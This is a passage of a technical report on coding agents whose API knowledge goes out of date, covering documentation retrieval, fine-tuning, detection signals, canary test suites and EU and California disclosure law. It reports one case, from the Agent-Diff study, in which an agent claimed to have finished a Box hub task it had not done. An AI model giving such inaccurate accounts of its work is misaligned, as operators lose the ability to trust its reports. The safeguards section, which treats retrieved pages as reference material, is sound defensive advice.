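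Signatures help more with changed APIs than with new ones. For new APIs, adding the signature to the examples raised success only from 68.5% to 69.1%. For APIs whose signatures had changed, it raised success from 61.2% to 71.4%, and with the fresh examples the gain was 15 points. A signature can list options that an example leaves out. For instance, a function in the image library diffusers used to take two arguments and later gained a third, `output_type`, which defaults to a NumPy array, so an example with two arguments doesn't show that the option exists.

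All five other models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, also did better with examples than with signatures. Changed APIs were not always harder than new ones. With everything supplied, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.8% on changed APIs and 70.6% on new ones. Liu and colleagues had told the task generator to require the updated interface, which probably made the change harder to overlook.

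### Why search loses part of the benefit

In those tests, the model received information about the right API, but an agent usually has to find that information itself. Liu and colleagues simulated this by cutting the documentation of every API in the same field into overlapping pieces of up to 512 words. A search program then gave the model the five pieces most similar to the task. The success rate fell from 71.4% with the full documentation to 51.0% with the retrieved pieces.

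In 23% of tasks, none of the five pieces of documentation the search returned was about the right API, and the model solved just 1.9% of those tasks. It solved 65.3% of the rest, compared with 74.7% when it received the same API's documentation directly. Failed searches therefore explain about 13 of the 20 percentage points lost, and the other 7 come from tasks where the search found the right API.

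A search can find the right API and still leave out details the model needs. The piece about that API might contain the end of an explanation but not the signature or examples. The other four pieces may describe similar functions, whose names and parameters the model can confuse with the right ones. Liu and colleagues did not measure these causes separately.

A coding agent can avoid much of this loss. If it knows the function's name, it can open that function's full documentation, and if the first result is incomplete, it can read the whole page or search again. Simple keyword search may be good enough to find the page. *MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) tested a materials science agent on 500 questions about a simulation program's documentation. The agent answered 99.6% correctly with keyword search and 99.0% with a search that compares meanings.

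Adding more documentation does not reliably help. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in copies of four online services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The documentation for the relevant service took up 3,200 to 10,000 tokens, and the full set for all four services about 22,300. Supplying either raised the share of tasks completed by about 7 percentage points. On a score that gives partial credit, the relevant documentation added 2.4 points on average and the full set only 0.2, and neither gain was statistically clear. On Linear tasks, the full set lowered the average score by 4 points.

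### An API that the models had not seen

In July 2025, the file-storage service Box introduced an API for *hubs*, which are shared pages that gather files from different folders. Most of the models in Agent-Diff had earlier training cutoffs, so Pysklo and colleagues could compare tasks that needed the new API with tasks that used Box's older functions.

Documentation raised the average score by 19.0 points on hub tasks (95% interval 9.8 to 30.8) and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks (−0.9 to 7.8). The two strongest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Devstral, gained about 31 points on hub tasks and nothing on the others. Documentation therefore helps most where the model lacks knowledge, and a long description of a familiar, unchanged API may add cost without improving the score.

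In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to gather research files in a hub. Without documentation, it listed the folders and then tried an older Box feature called collections. The service returned empty responses, and the only collection the agent found was "Favorites". The agent still reported that it had finished the task. With the documentation, it created the hub, found the folder, added the files and listed the hub's contents to check them.

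Anyone who read only the first report would have believed that the hub existed. Pysklo and colleagues caught the error because they compared the service's data before and after each run. An operator can do a similar check by having a program read the result back from the service instead of relying on the agent's summary. Pysklo and colleagues also had a language model label the errors in 4,032 runs. The share of runs it labeled as containing hallucinations was 21 percentage points lower when agents had the relevant documentation.

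### What changing the weights adds

An operator with access to a model's weights can also train it further, for instance by supervised fine-tuning. RAFT is a variant in which the training prompts usually include the right documentation mixed with documentation for other APIs, so the model learns to pick out what it needs. *Knowledge editing* makes small changes to the model that are intended to insert or replace particular facts.

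Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with both kinds of fine-tuning and three editing methods, then tested it on 348 tasks about APIs that had not appeared in the training.

| Method | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |
| GRACE (editing) | 0.3% | 70.1% |
| MEMIT (editing) | 1.7% | 72.1% |
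| AlphaEdit-LoRA (editing) | 1.1% | 75.6% |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at using documentation, but almost unable to solve tasks without it. In 6.9% of tasks, the original model had the documentation for a function but wrote its own replacement anyway. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.3%. The fine-tuned (RAFT) model solved 69 of the 100 tasks that the original had failed, but failed 20 that the original had solved.

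The low scores in the middle column are no surprise, because the training did not cover the APIs in the test. This makes the comparison rather unfair to knowledge editing, which is meant to teach specific facts but was tested on different ones. Editing did not clearly improve the model's general use of documentation (the gain for AlphaEdit-LoRA could be chance), but the results don't show whether it can correct one known mistake, such as a changed parameter.

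Liu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can teach a particular API. They trained the model on two tasks for each of 296 APIs and tested it on a third, without documentation. The model solved 1.9% of the test tasks after their usual training and 19.5% after longer, more intensive training, although by then it could solve 97.4% of its practice tasks. Without fine-tuning, the model solved 65.6% of the test tasks when given the documentation.

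*Continued pretraining* resumes a model's original kind of training, using recent code and documentation. Unlike practice on a few hundred tasks, it could in principle give the model broad knowledge of new releases. Liu and colleagues list it as an option but did not test it. It requires access to the weights, a large collection of recent text and far more computation than fine-tuning, and it risks catastrophic forgetting. The training data would still contain little about the newest releases, and the resulting model would start to go out of date again.

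For most operators, the practical way to get new weights is to switch to a newer model. Zhang and Yakobson asked five models 300 multiple-choice questions about pymatgen's source code, with and without a tool for searching that code. Their results allow a rough comparison between switching models and using retrieval.

| Model | Release | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 76.3% | 87.7% |
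| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 87.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 86.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | December 2025 | 90.0% | 98.7% |

Moving from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.0 Flash without search added 13.7 points, slightly more than giving 2.0 Flash search did. But GPT-4.1 with search beat every newer model without it, and the newest models still gained 9 to 12 points from search. Newer models also made better use of what they found, so combining a newer model with search works best.

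Search helped most with a little-known package. On questions about jobflow-remote, which runs calculations on remote computers, it raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's score from 76.3% to 97.3%. Search also gives the agent more to read, roughly 11,000 to 18,000 tokens per question in another comparison of search methods. The questions were multiple choice with four options, which is easier than writing working code, and they did not focus on APIs that had changed.

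Using a larger model can also raise the success rate. On 1,476 tasks shared by three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, success with full documentation rose from 71.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 85.0% for the 14-billion-parameter one. RAFT improved the smaller model by about as much, though on a different set of tasks. The 32-billion-parameter model was only slightly better than the 14-billion one, at 85.4%.

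Before switching, an operator should check that the new model's effective cutoff really is later, and try it on the project's own library versions.

### Safeguards for retrieved text

Text that an agent retrieves can itself be outdated or malicious. The following precautions reduce the risk.

- Let the agent use the installed package and a list of official documentation sites freely, and require approval for anything else.
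- Store the library version and date with every saved copy of documentation, and have a program compare that version with the project's lock file.
- Have the harness label retrieved pages as reference material, not as instructions from the user. An agent that reads the open web should not hold passwords or be able to publish code.
- Before accepting new code, confirm that each unfamiliar function and parameter exists in the installed package. Package names and version numbers from a web page still need the registry check.
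- Review changes to instruction files as carefully as changes to code, and give every version-specific line an owner and an expiry date.
- Require a test run after the agent has consulted documentation and written code.

The last precaution is needed because Gao and Chen found that agents ran tests about a quarter as often in the three steps after consulting documentation as they did at other times. Agents read more at the start of a task, when there is little to test, but the difference remained after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the task. The study can't show that reading caused agents to test less.

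### A recommended order of measures

The order below starts with the cheapest measures and those with the best evidence. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. Give the agent access to the installed package and to documentation for exactly that version. For a hosted service, supply the provider's current specification, and only for the service the task uses.
2. Put a short pointer to this documentation in the project's instruction file, and tell the agent to look at the project before it reads.
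3. For APIs that cause repeated errors, add a working example and the full signature. If the API has changed, state the old form, the new form and the version in which it changed.
4. Have the agent compare its code with the documentation and then run it against the installed version. Include a test written from the release note.
5. Allow web search for what the first sources lack, such as a service's shutdown date or a known bug.
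6. Try a newer or larger model on the same tasks, with the same documentation. Without the documentation, the comparison would reward knowledge that the agent could simply have looked up.
7. Consider fine-tuning if the operator controls the weights and the model still misuses documentation that it has in front of it. The training prompts should include documentation, as in RAFT, and the test should use APIs that the training left out.
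8. Leave continued pretraining to organisations with a large body of private or specialised code and the means to repeat the training as that code changes.

After each step, the operator can rerun the project's own dated tasks and stop once the share of uncaught errors is below the limit chosen for the review date.

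## Detecting outdated knowledge in a running agent

A forecast gives an operator a date for the first review, but an agent's knowledge may go out of date sooner. The agent is unlikely to detect this itself, because models often act on old knowledge even when they have today's date and have learned the newer fact. Errors and warnings from the tools around the agent are better evidence. A small set of scheduled tests can catch some of what those tools miss.

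### What an agent would need in order to notice

An agent would need to know today's date, the date its knowledge ends, and which kinds of facts are likely to have changed in between. It could then decide to check what it knows about a cloud provider's API but not about a sorting algorithm.

A model can't tell the current date from its weights, so the harness has to supply it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked small open models about 18 recurring facts. Some answers were correct for about 2023, near the models' cutoff, and others were years older, so the answers didn't imply a single current year. A model that doesn't account for the time since its cutoff may reject correct information, as DeepSeek did with version numbers newer than its training data.

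Models also tend to misstate their own cutoffs, but they may still recognise which facts they don't know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. In one prompt the model chose a value from a list, and in another it also indicated whether it knew the value or was guessing. GPT-5 got 76% of the scored facts right but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. It claimed to know almost nothing about the period after its knowledge ended. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge for seven more quarters, until early 2023. For an agent, GPT-5's underconfidence is less harmful because it leads only to unnecessary lookups.

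Each of those questions is about a specific month, and the model either saw that month's figure in training or didn't. A question about an API seldom includes a date, and the model already has an answer that used to be right. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) studied this harder case by testing six open models, with up to nine billion parameters, on 1,342 facts that can change, such as who coaches a team or owns a company.

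The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen outdated fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen current one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores based on the model's uncertainty about its answer reached only 0.49 to 0.57. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.83 to 0.95. The models can't have learned about changes after their cutoffs, so the classifier may rely on something correlated with change. Operators of hosted models can't read the activations, so the uncertainty result matters more to them. A harness that looks things up only when the model seems unsure will miss many outdated facts.

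### Models that know about a change but don't use it

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses this reform to test whether models apply an update they have learned. The test gave 67 models the old addresses of various places and asked which province each place is in. Twenty models knew about the reform, meaning they named the new province in at least half of the questions that mentioned the reform. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers.

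The answers depended heavily on where the model found the date. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. A tool that returned the date hardly helped. Five of six models never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and then gave the old province every time. Starting the question with "as of" and the month worked much better. With reasoning on, seven of eight models then never gave only the old province.

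Phan and Nguyen planned the comparison of date positions after seeing their main results, and it used only 80 questions and single runs. Someone who asks about an old address may also want an answer in the old terms. That can't fully explain the outdated answers, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of wards when the question used a current ward name that had also existed before the reform.

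This is direct evidence about training knowledge, although it comes from geography. The equivalent for a coding agent is to put the date and the installed versions in the task itself as well as in the system prompt. This will help only with changes the model has learned about. Most of the models that didn't know about the reform gave the same answers with or without a date, which may partly explain why naming a library version had so little effect in LibEvoBench.

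An agent can also fail to check whether its knowledge applies to the software version it is working with. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent fixing a bug in a project pinned to old versions of Django, a Python web framework. The agent assumed that a newer Django setting applied and searched for evidence about it without first checking which version the project had installed.

### Evidence about memory and elapsed time

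Several studies of agents and time concern facts in the conversation, and say little about knowledge in the weights.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents repeat a lookup once enough time has passed. An agent that checked a share price a few seconds ago can reuse it, but one that checked yesterday should call the tool again. Their benchmark, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations, each with three different gaps before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call the tool or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. The score is

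½ × (share of needed calls made + share of unneeded calls avoided),

so a model that always calls the tool scores 50%, and so does one that never calls it. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time made little or no difference. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and further training greatly improved the small open models that the researchers tried it on. All 18 models are old by now.

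*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could call a clock. In the test, a user books an appointment, returns to the conversation weeks after the appointment has passed, and asks how to plan the evening. When the prompt left out the date, four models that showed their reasoning called the clock in 157 of 168 cases. Of 346 answers given after the appointment had passed, 342 came with reasoning that noted this, but 116 of those 342 still told the user to prepare for the appointment.

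DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 58 of 87 answers, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 84. In 123 matched pairs across all five models in the study, answers that treated the appointment as still to come fell from 73 to zero when the harness stated outright that the date had passed. A harness should therefore tell the agent what a date implies. For example, "The installed pandas release is newer than your training data, so check each function before you call it" is likely to be more useful than today's date alone.

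The benchmark *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do with memories about a user that are no longer true. For example, a user says they cycle to work and much later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop recommending cycling, even though the user never said they had stopped. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, each with three questions. One is whether the old fact still holds, one assumes that it does, and one is a request for advice that depends on the new fact.

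Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. In the easier scenarios, where both statements concern the same fact, Gemini got 92% of the direct questions right but only 30% of those that assumed the old fact was still true. Coding requests often make this kind of outdated assumption, as in "tidy up our `torch.lstsq` call", but STALE didn't test any. Changes to the memory software can solve much of the problem. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that marks old entries as outdated when new information arrives, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

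Adding the date to the system prompt also affects answers that have nothing to do with time. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six open models on four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming, changing only the date that the chat template inserts. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of test items switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Most of the switches cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by a median of 2.3 percentage points. Repeated runs with the same date and settings gave identical answers.

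The tasks in that study don't depend on the date, so the results don't show whether models detect that time has passed since their training cutoff. The results do matter for testing, because an agent that passes a task one day and fails it the next may have failed only because the date changed.

Better prompts can help a search agent answer questions about current facts, though it may still get most of them wrong. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026), an agent answered 16.0% of such questions correctly with its original prompt. This rose to 30.6% after the researchers stressed the current time in the prompt and told the agent to turn expressions such as "yesterday" into dates and to keep dates found in old pages separate from today's date.

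### Signals from tools and reviewers

An operator can collect better evidence from the agent's tools and the people who review its work. The table starts with the signals that point most clearly to outdated knowledge. This order is a judgement, as none of the studies here compares the signals.

| Signal | What it can catch | Silent failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type errors against the installed versions | removed or renamed functions, wrong parameters | calls that now return a different result; arguments of the same type in the wrong order |
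| Deprecation warnings | old calls that still work | changes the maintainers did not announce |
| Failed lookups | packages, versions and web addresses that do not exist | outdated ones that still exist |
| Repeated retries | trouble of any kind | anything that runs at the first attempt |
| Registry differences | outdated version numbers | outdated code written for a current version |
| Human corrections | possibly anything | whatever reviewers overlook or don't know |

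**Compiler and type errors.** An error such as "module has no attribute" or "unexpected keyword argument" is strong evidence if the harness also searches for the missing name in other releases of the library. If the name exists only in older releases, the agent's knowledge is probably outdated. If it exists only in newer ones, the agent wrote for a version the project doesn't have yet, and if it exists in none, the agent probably invented it. Python checks very little before a program runs, so operators need a type checker as well as tests. Neither a compiler nor a type checker would catch the swapped arguments in `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)`, because both are matrices.

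**Deprecation warnings** are the earliest of the signals because they arrive while the code still works. By default, Python hides each `DeprecationWarning` unless the outdated call is in the main script, so the harness should switch these warnings on for every test run. It should also compare the warnings before and after the agent's edit, because many will come from existing code. Some changes come without any notice, or with notice only after the old call has stopped working, as He and Xiao found for many Python APIs.

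When a package manager can't find a version, or a web service returns "not found", the agent may be relying on outdated knowledge from its training. The cause can also be a typo, a private package or a network fault. Outdated knowledge doesn't always produce an error, though. An old package that its maintainers have replaced with another usually stays in the registry, so installing it raises no error. A web service that ignores unknown filters also returns no error when the agent uses an outdated filter.

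**Retries.** An agent that needs six attempts to get a program running may have outdated knowledge of the library, or it may have a hard task, an unreliable test or a bug in its harness. Retries are most useful as a signal of outdated knowledge when counted separately for each library. If attempts double in tasks that use one library and stay level elsewhere, that library's release notes are a good place to look for a change.

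**Registry differences.** A script can compare every version the agent declares with the latest one in the registry. This takes little work and covers every dependency, but a single difference is weak evidence that the agent's knowledge is outdated. A project may need the older version, and even newly released models choose old versions. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, some models also write version numbers from after their cutoff, in up to 3.75% of cases for most models, so a recent number doesn't prove that the agent looked it up. A gap that grows from month to month is stronger evidence.

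**Human corrections.** When a reviewer replaces an outdated call and explains why, the correction is better evidence than any of the automatic signals. Human corrections are also the only signal in the table that can catch a call that runs and passes the tests but does the wrong thing. However, there are few of them, and they come late. They are easier to count if reviewers choose a reason, such as "outdated API", when they reject a change.

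Counting the tasks that contain a signal is better than counting the signals, since one wrong belief can cause twenty errors in a single task. If 4% of an agent's tasks normally contain an error of the "exists only in older releases" type, the operator would expect eight such tasks in a month with 200 tasks. The chance of seeing 16 or more is below 1% if tasks are independent, so a month like that is worth investigating.

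The agent might have spent that month on a project with more difficult libraries. An operator can't tell from counts of ordinary work whether the software changed or the work did, so they also need tasks that stay the same.

### Designing a canary suite

A *canary task* is a fixed test task that runs on a schedule. A falling pass rate is a sign that the agent is becoming less reliable. A useful suite has two groups of canary tasks.

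The first group is *recent-release tasks*, which use the libraries the agent works with most. Each run installs the latest stable release of these libraries before the agent starts. If the operator pinned the versions, the suite would never test the agent on a new release. The second group is *stable tasks*, which act as a control. They use functions that haven't changed for years, and every package in their environment stays pinned.

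Because the software in the first group keeps changing, someone must maintain a reference solution for each of its tasks. A program runs this solution first. If it fails on a new release, the release has changed something the task depends on, and a person must update the solution, and perhaps the test, before the agent's result counts. This check is also useful in itself because it detects such changes without any model calls.

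Canary tasks can come from release notes, as in the dated tests described earlier, and from the project's history. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a system that turns old bugs into three kinds of task: finding the bug in a code change, repairing it, and writing a test that exposes it. The evaluator keeps the reference answers. Some canary tasks should cover silent failures by checking the result of a call whose meaning has changed. The operator can also include jobs in which agents tend to write version numbers from memory, such as creating a GitHub Actions workflow.

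Everything else should stay the same from run to run:

- the model snapshot and its settings, including the amount of reasoning
- the harness version, tools, system prompt and instruction files
- the time limit and the number of attempts allowed.

The harness belongs on this list because it can change the results by itself. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) traced drops in a coding agent's quality to changes in its harness. The project had more than 300 automated tests, but none measured how well the agent did on representative coding tasks, and the drops reached users. Small prompt edits can also change results. In Phan and Nguyen's tests, adding a plain "you are a helpful assistant" prompt moved some individual results by up to 45 points.

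Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date given to the agent, which is right for tasks that have nothing to do with time. In recent-release tasks, however, the agent would eventually encounter packages released after the fixed date. A more realistic compromise is to use the actual date for both groups of tasks, record it with every result, and ignore single tasks that switch between pass and fail. If the pass rate falls, the operator can repeat the run with an earlier date to see whether the date caused the drop.

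### Telling a changed world from a changed model

The two groups together narrow down the cause of a fall.

| Recent-release tasks | Stable tasks | Most likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| fall | hold | the software changed | run the failed tasks on the previous releases |
| fall | fall | the model, harness or test machine changed | run both groups with the last known good setup |
| hold | fall | a fault in the pinned environment, or a model change that affects older code | run the reference solutions, then the old setup |
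| hold | hold | no change large enough to detect | none until the next run |

Suppose the pass rate on recent-release tasks falls from 90% to 78%, while the rate on stable tasks falls from 92% to 90%. The operator reruns the failed tasks with last month's library versions, and most pass. The model can evidently still do the work, and the new releases caused the drop. If the tasks had also failed with last month's versions, the operator would check the model and the harness instead.

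A broken documentation tool would produce the same pattern as a changed world, because the agent needs documentation mainly for new releases. The logs record whether the tool returned anything. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a testing system for coding agents that helps with this kind of diagnosis by keeping the full record of each run and the reason it ended. The system also automatically compares scheduled runs with an earlier *anchor run* and flags differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

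The provider of a hosted model may change it without changing its name, and even an unchanged model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. When Phan and Nguyen ran the same 80 questions three times, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B gave the same kind of answer all three times on 80% to 100% of the questions. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the share was under 60% in the least stable conditions. Overall rates differed by up to 10 percentage points between repeats. A single run is therefore a poor baseline, and an operator should average several.

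### How many tasks the suite needs

Take an agent that normally passes 90% of the recent-release tasks. The operator wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the true rate falls to 80%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each run. If the baseline p₀ is well established and p₁ is the lower rate, the number of tasks is about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, the formula gives

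n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69.

The number of tasks needed to detect a fall depends most on the size of the fall. About 20 tasks are enough to detect a fall to 70%, but detecting a fall to 85% takes about 250.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of tasks needed because failures come in whole numbers. With 69 tasks and an alarm at 12 or more failures, the exact chance of a false alarm is 4% and the chance of detecting the fall is 75%. A suite of 78 tasks with an alarm at 13 or more failures meets both targets.

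The 69 tasks must also be independent. Running 23 tasks three times each isn't enough, because an agent may give mostly the same answers each time, as in the YUL experiment. Tasks that share a library also tend to fail together. If each library has m tasks and the correlation between their results is ρ, the suite needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many tasks. Five tasks per library and a correlation of 0.25 would double the number to 138. Phan and Nguyen assumed a factor of about two for questions that shared a province, and concluded that their sets of 80 could detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more.

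If the baseline comes from one earlier run on different tasks, its uncertainty also counts, so each run needs about 157 tasks. Comparing the two groups is also less precise. In the example above, the recent-release tasks fell by 10 points more than the stable tasks. With 69 tasks in each group and well-established baselines, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the difference could still be due to chance. The control helps show where to look first, and repeating the tasks on older versions can then confirm or rule out the suspected cause.

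### Running the suite every week

At a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly runs would produce about 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%.

| Rule | False alarms per year | Chance of detecting a fall to 80% in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, 69 tasks, 5% | 2.6 | 80% |
| Monthly, 69 tasks, 5% | 0.6 | 80% |
| Weekly, 107 tasks, 1% | 0.5 | 80% |
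| Weekly, 69 tasks, 5%, with an immediate repeat that must also fail | 0.1 | 64% |

Repeating the test is usually the best choice because it requires an extra run only after a bad one. It is less likely to detect a real fall in any given week, but the fall will still be there the following week, and the chance of having caught it after three weeks is about 95%. Repeating does less to prevent false alarms if the model makes the same mistakes every time, so it helps to include some tasks in the second run that weren't in the first.

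Judging each week separately also discards information about a slow decline. A running score called a CUSUM keeps that information by combining results across weeks. Each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 to the score and each pass adds ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12, but the score never drops below zero. With 69 tasks a week, an agent that passes 90% would lose about 2.5 points in an average week, so its score stays near zero. An agent that passes 80% gains about 3 points. The operator simulates many weeks at 90% and sets the alarm level to keep the number of false alarms acceptable.

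Cost may limit how often an operator can run the suite, since every task is a full agent session. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a method for testing agents whose results vary, reports cutting the cost of one regression check from hundreds of dollars to under ten. An operator can also limit cost by running the suite only once a month, plus whenever a major dependency publishes a release.

The suite also goes out of date. Liu and colleagues point out that whether an API is new depends on the model, so a fixed benchmark becomes less informative as newer models learn more recent code. A project may also stop using a library that many of the tasks depend on. Replacing about a quarter of the recent-release tasks every three months keeps the suite relevant while leaving most of its results comparable over time. On the day of the change, the agent should do both the old and the new tasks. If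 it passes 90% of the old ones and 84% of the new ones, the new tasks are probably harder, and the baseline should change to match. The stable tasks should change as rarely as possible.

### What to do after an alarm

The operator should first repeat the run and check that the reference solutions still pass. If the failures are silent or affect security, however, the operator should restrict the agent right away, before finding the cause. Otherwise, the operator can wait for the results of the repeat run before restricting it.

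**Permission restrictions** should be no wider than the problem. If nine of 14 failed tasks involve one library, a hook can require a person's approval for changes that import it, while the agent continues with other work. Stronger measures are to stop the agent from adding dependencies, let it propose changes but not merge them, or remove its access to live systems. The restriction should end when the agent passes the suite again, so that someone has a reason to fix the cause.

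If the software has changed, the easiest remedy is usually to supply documentation for the new release and correct the instruction files. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), four agents took the required action more often with updated instructions than with old ones, by 23 percentage points on average. Adding a correct line isn't enough if an old one remains. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), agents follow an outdated file even when they recognise that the code contradicts it.

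That paper separates rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and the agent should follow it. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so the agent can check whether it is still true. An operator can mark the descriptions in an instruction file and tell the agent to trust the code when a description disagrees with it.

The agent then has to repeat both groups of tasks, because a correction can cause errors where its knowledge was still right. In one set of Phan and Nguyen's questions about places the reform did not change, mentioning the reform lowered Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy from 99% to 33%. A note that "many functions have changed" might similarly lead an agent to rewrite calls that still work. Naming the function, its old form and its new form is safer. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* recommends that every change to a harness pass both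 human approval and a regression check before anyone uses it.

**Replacing the model** makes sense if the failures continue even when the agent has correct documentation, or if they are spread over so many libraries that nobody can keep the instructions up to date. If scores fell on both groups of tasks, the operator should first go back to the previous harness and model snapshot, if they are still available, because a new model wouldn't fix a broken harness.

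The old and new models should do the same tasks with the same documentation. Only tasks that one model passes and the other fails help to decide between them. Suppose the new model passes ten tasks that the old one failed, and fails three that the old one passed. If the models were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would happen by chance about 4.6% of the time. The tasks should include some that use the project's pinned library versions, because a newer model may do worse on those.

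A new model needs its own baseline. If it has learned the releases in the suite, the suite also needs tasks on newer releases. The new model may also need fewer instructions. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* replayed four past failures on a current model, and three didn't recur, with or without the fixes written for them. Nothing had signalled that those fixes were no longer needed. After changing models, the operator can run the suite with and without the older rules and delete the ones that make no difference.

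## What laws, standards and contracts require after deployment

None of the laws below requires anyone to test how old an agent's knowledge is. Two of them require model developers to give a date for the training data. A company that ships agent-written code has its firmest duties under product-security law, which applies to finished software regardless of who or what wrote it.

The two laws that matter most are the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act, both from 2024. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and also covers general-purpose models. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. The table shows the legal position on 5 December 2026.

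| Who has the duty | Duty | Status | Does it cover outdated knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI Act: public summary of training content | binding since 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 | expressly, through a data-collection date |
| Model developer | California's AB 2013: summary of training datasets | binding since 1 January 2026 | expressly, through a collection period |
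| Maker of the agent | AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | binding, for high-risk systems only; main rules from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | by implication |
| Organisation using the agent | AI Act, Article 26 | as for Article 15 | by implication |
| Maker and user of any AI system | AI Act, Article 4: staff knowledge of AI | binding since 2 February 2025; relaxed in July 2026 | by implication |
| Maker of a product containing the code | Cyber Resilience Act | reporting since 11 September 2026; main rules from 11 December 2027 | by implication, through vulnerabilities |
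| Anyone | NIST, ISO and OpenSSF guidance | voluntary | partly expressly |

### What model developers must disclose

Every developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes developers of open-source models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine a developer that fails to publish a summary up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

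Developers must use the Commission's template to state the latest month in which they collected or obtained training data, and whether the model continues to learn from newer data. No other EU rule comes as close to requiring developers to declare a training cutoff.

The month in that field can be much later than the effective cutoff. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that the summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. If a developer stops collecting web pages in June 2025 and adds a few thousand practice examples in March 2026, the correct entry is March 2026, although the model knows almost nothing about software released that winter. Text can also be collected years after it was written, as with the RedPajama models. An operator should therefore treat the month as the latest possible cutoff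 and still test the model.

For a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model, the date for most of the model's knowledge is in the original developer's training data summary. Under Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Most people who fine-tune a model use far less, so they don't have to publish a summary. Those who do become providers report only the data they added and refer to the original model's summary for the rest.

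Developers must also give technical information to companies that build products on their models. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum, which includes the release date and the type and origin of the training data, but not the cutoff. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice for these developers, has fields for the release date and the length of training, but not for the date the data ends. Developers of qualifying open-source models are exempt from the code's documentation measures, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. So for an open-weight model, the public summary may be the only document in which the law guarantees a date.

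California's AB 2013 requires developers who offer generative AI to people in the state to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must include the period in which they collected the data and when they first used the datasets in development. A collection period is more informative than a single cutoff month, but it doesn't show how little of the data comes from the final months.

### Accuracy and monitoring rules for high-risk systems

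The AI Act's strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems. Under the Act, the maker of a system is the *provider* and the organisation using it is the *deployer*.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life cycle, and the provider must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment. The article specifically addresses systems that continue to learn after release, but it doesn't mention fixed models in changing surroundings.

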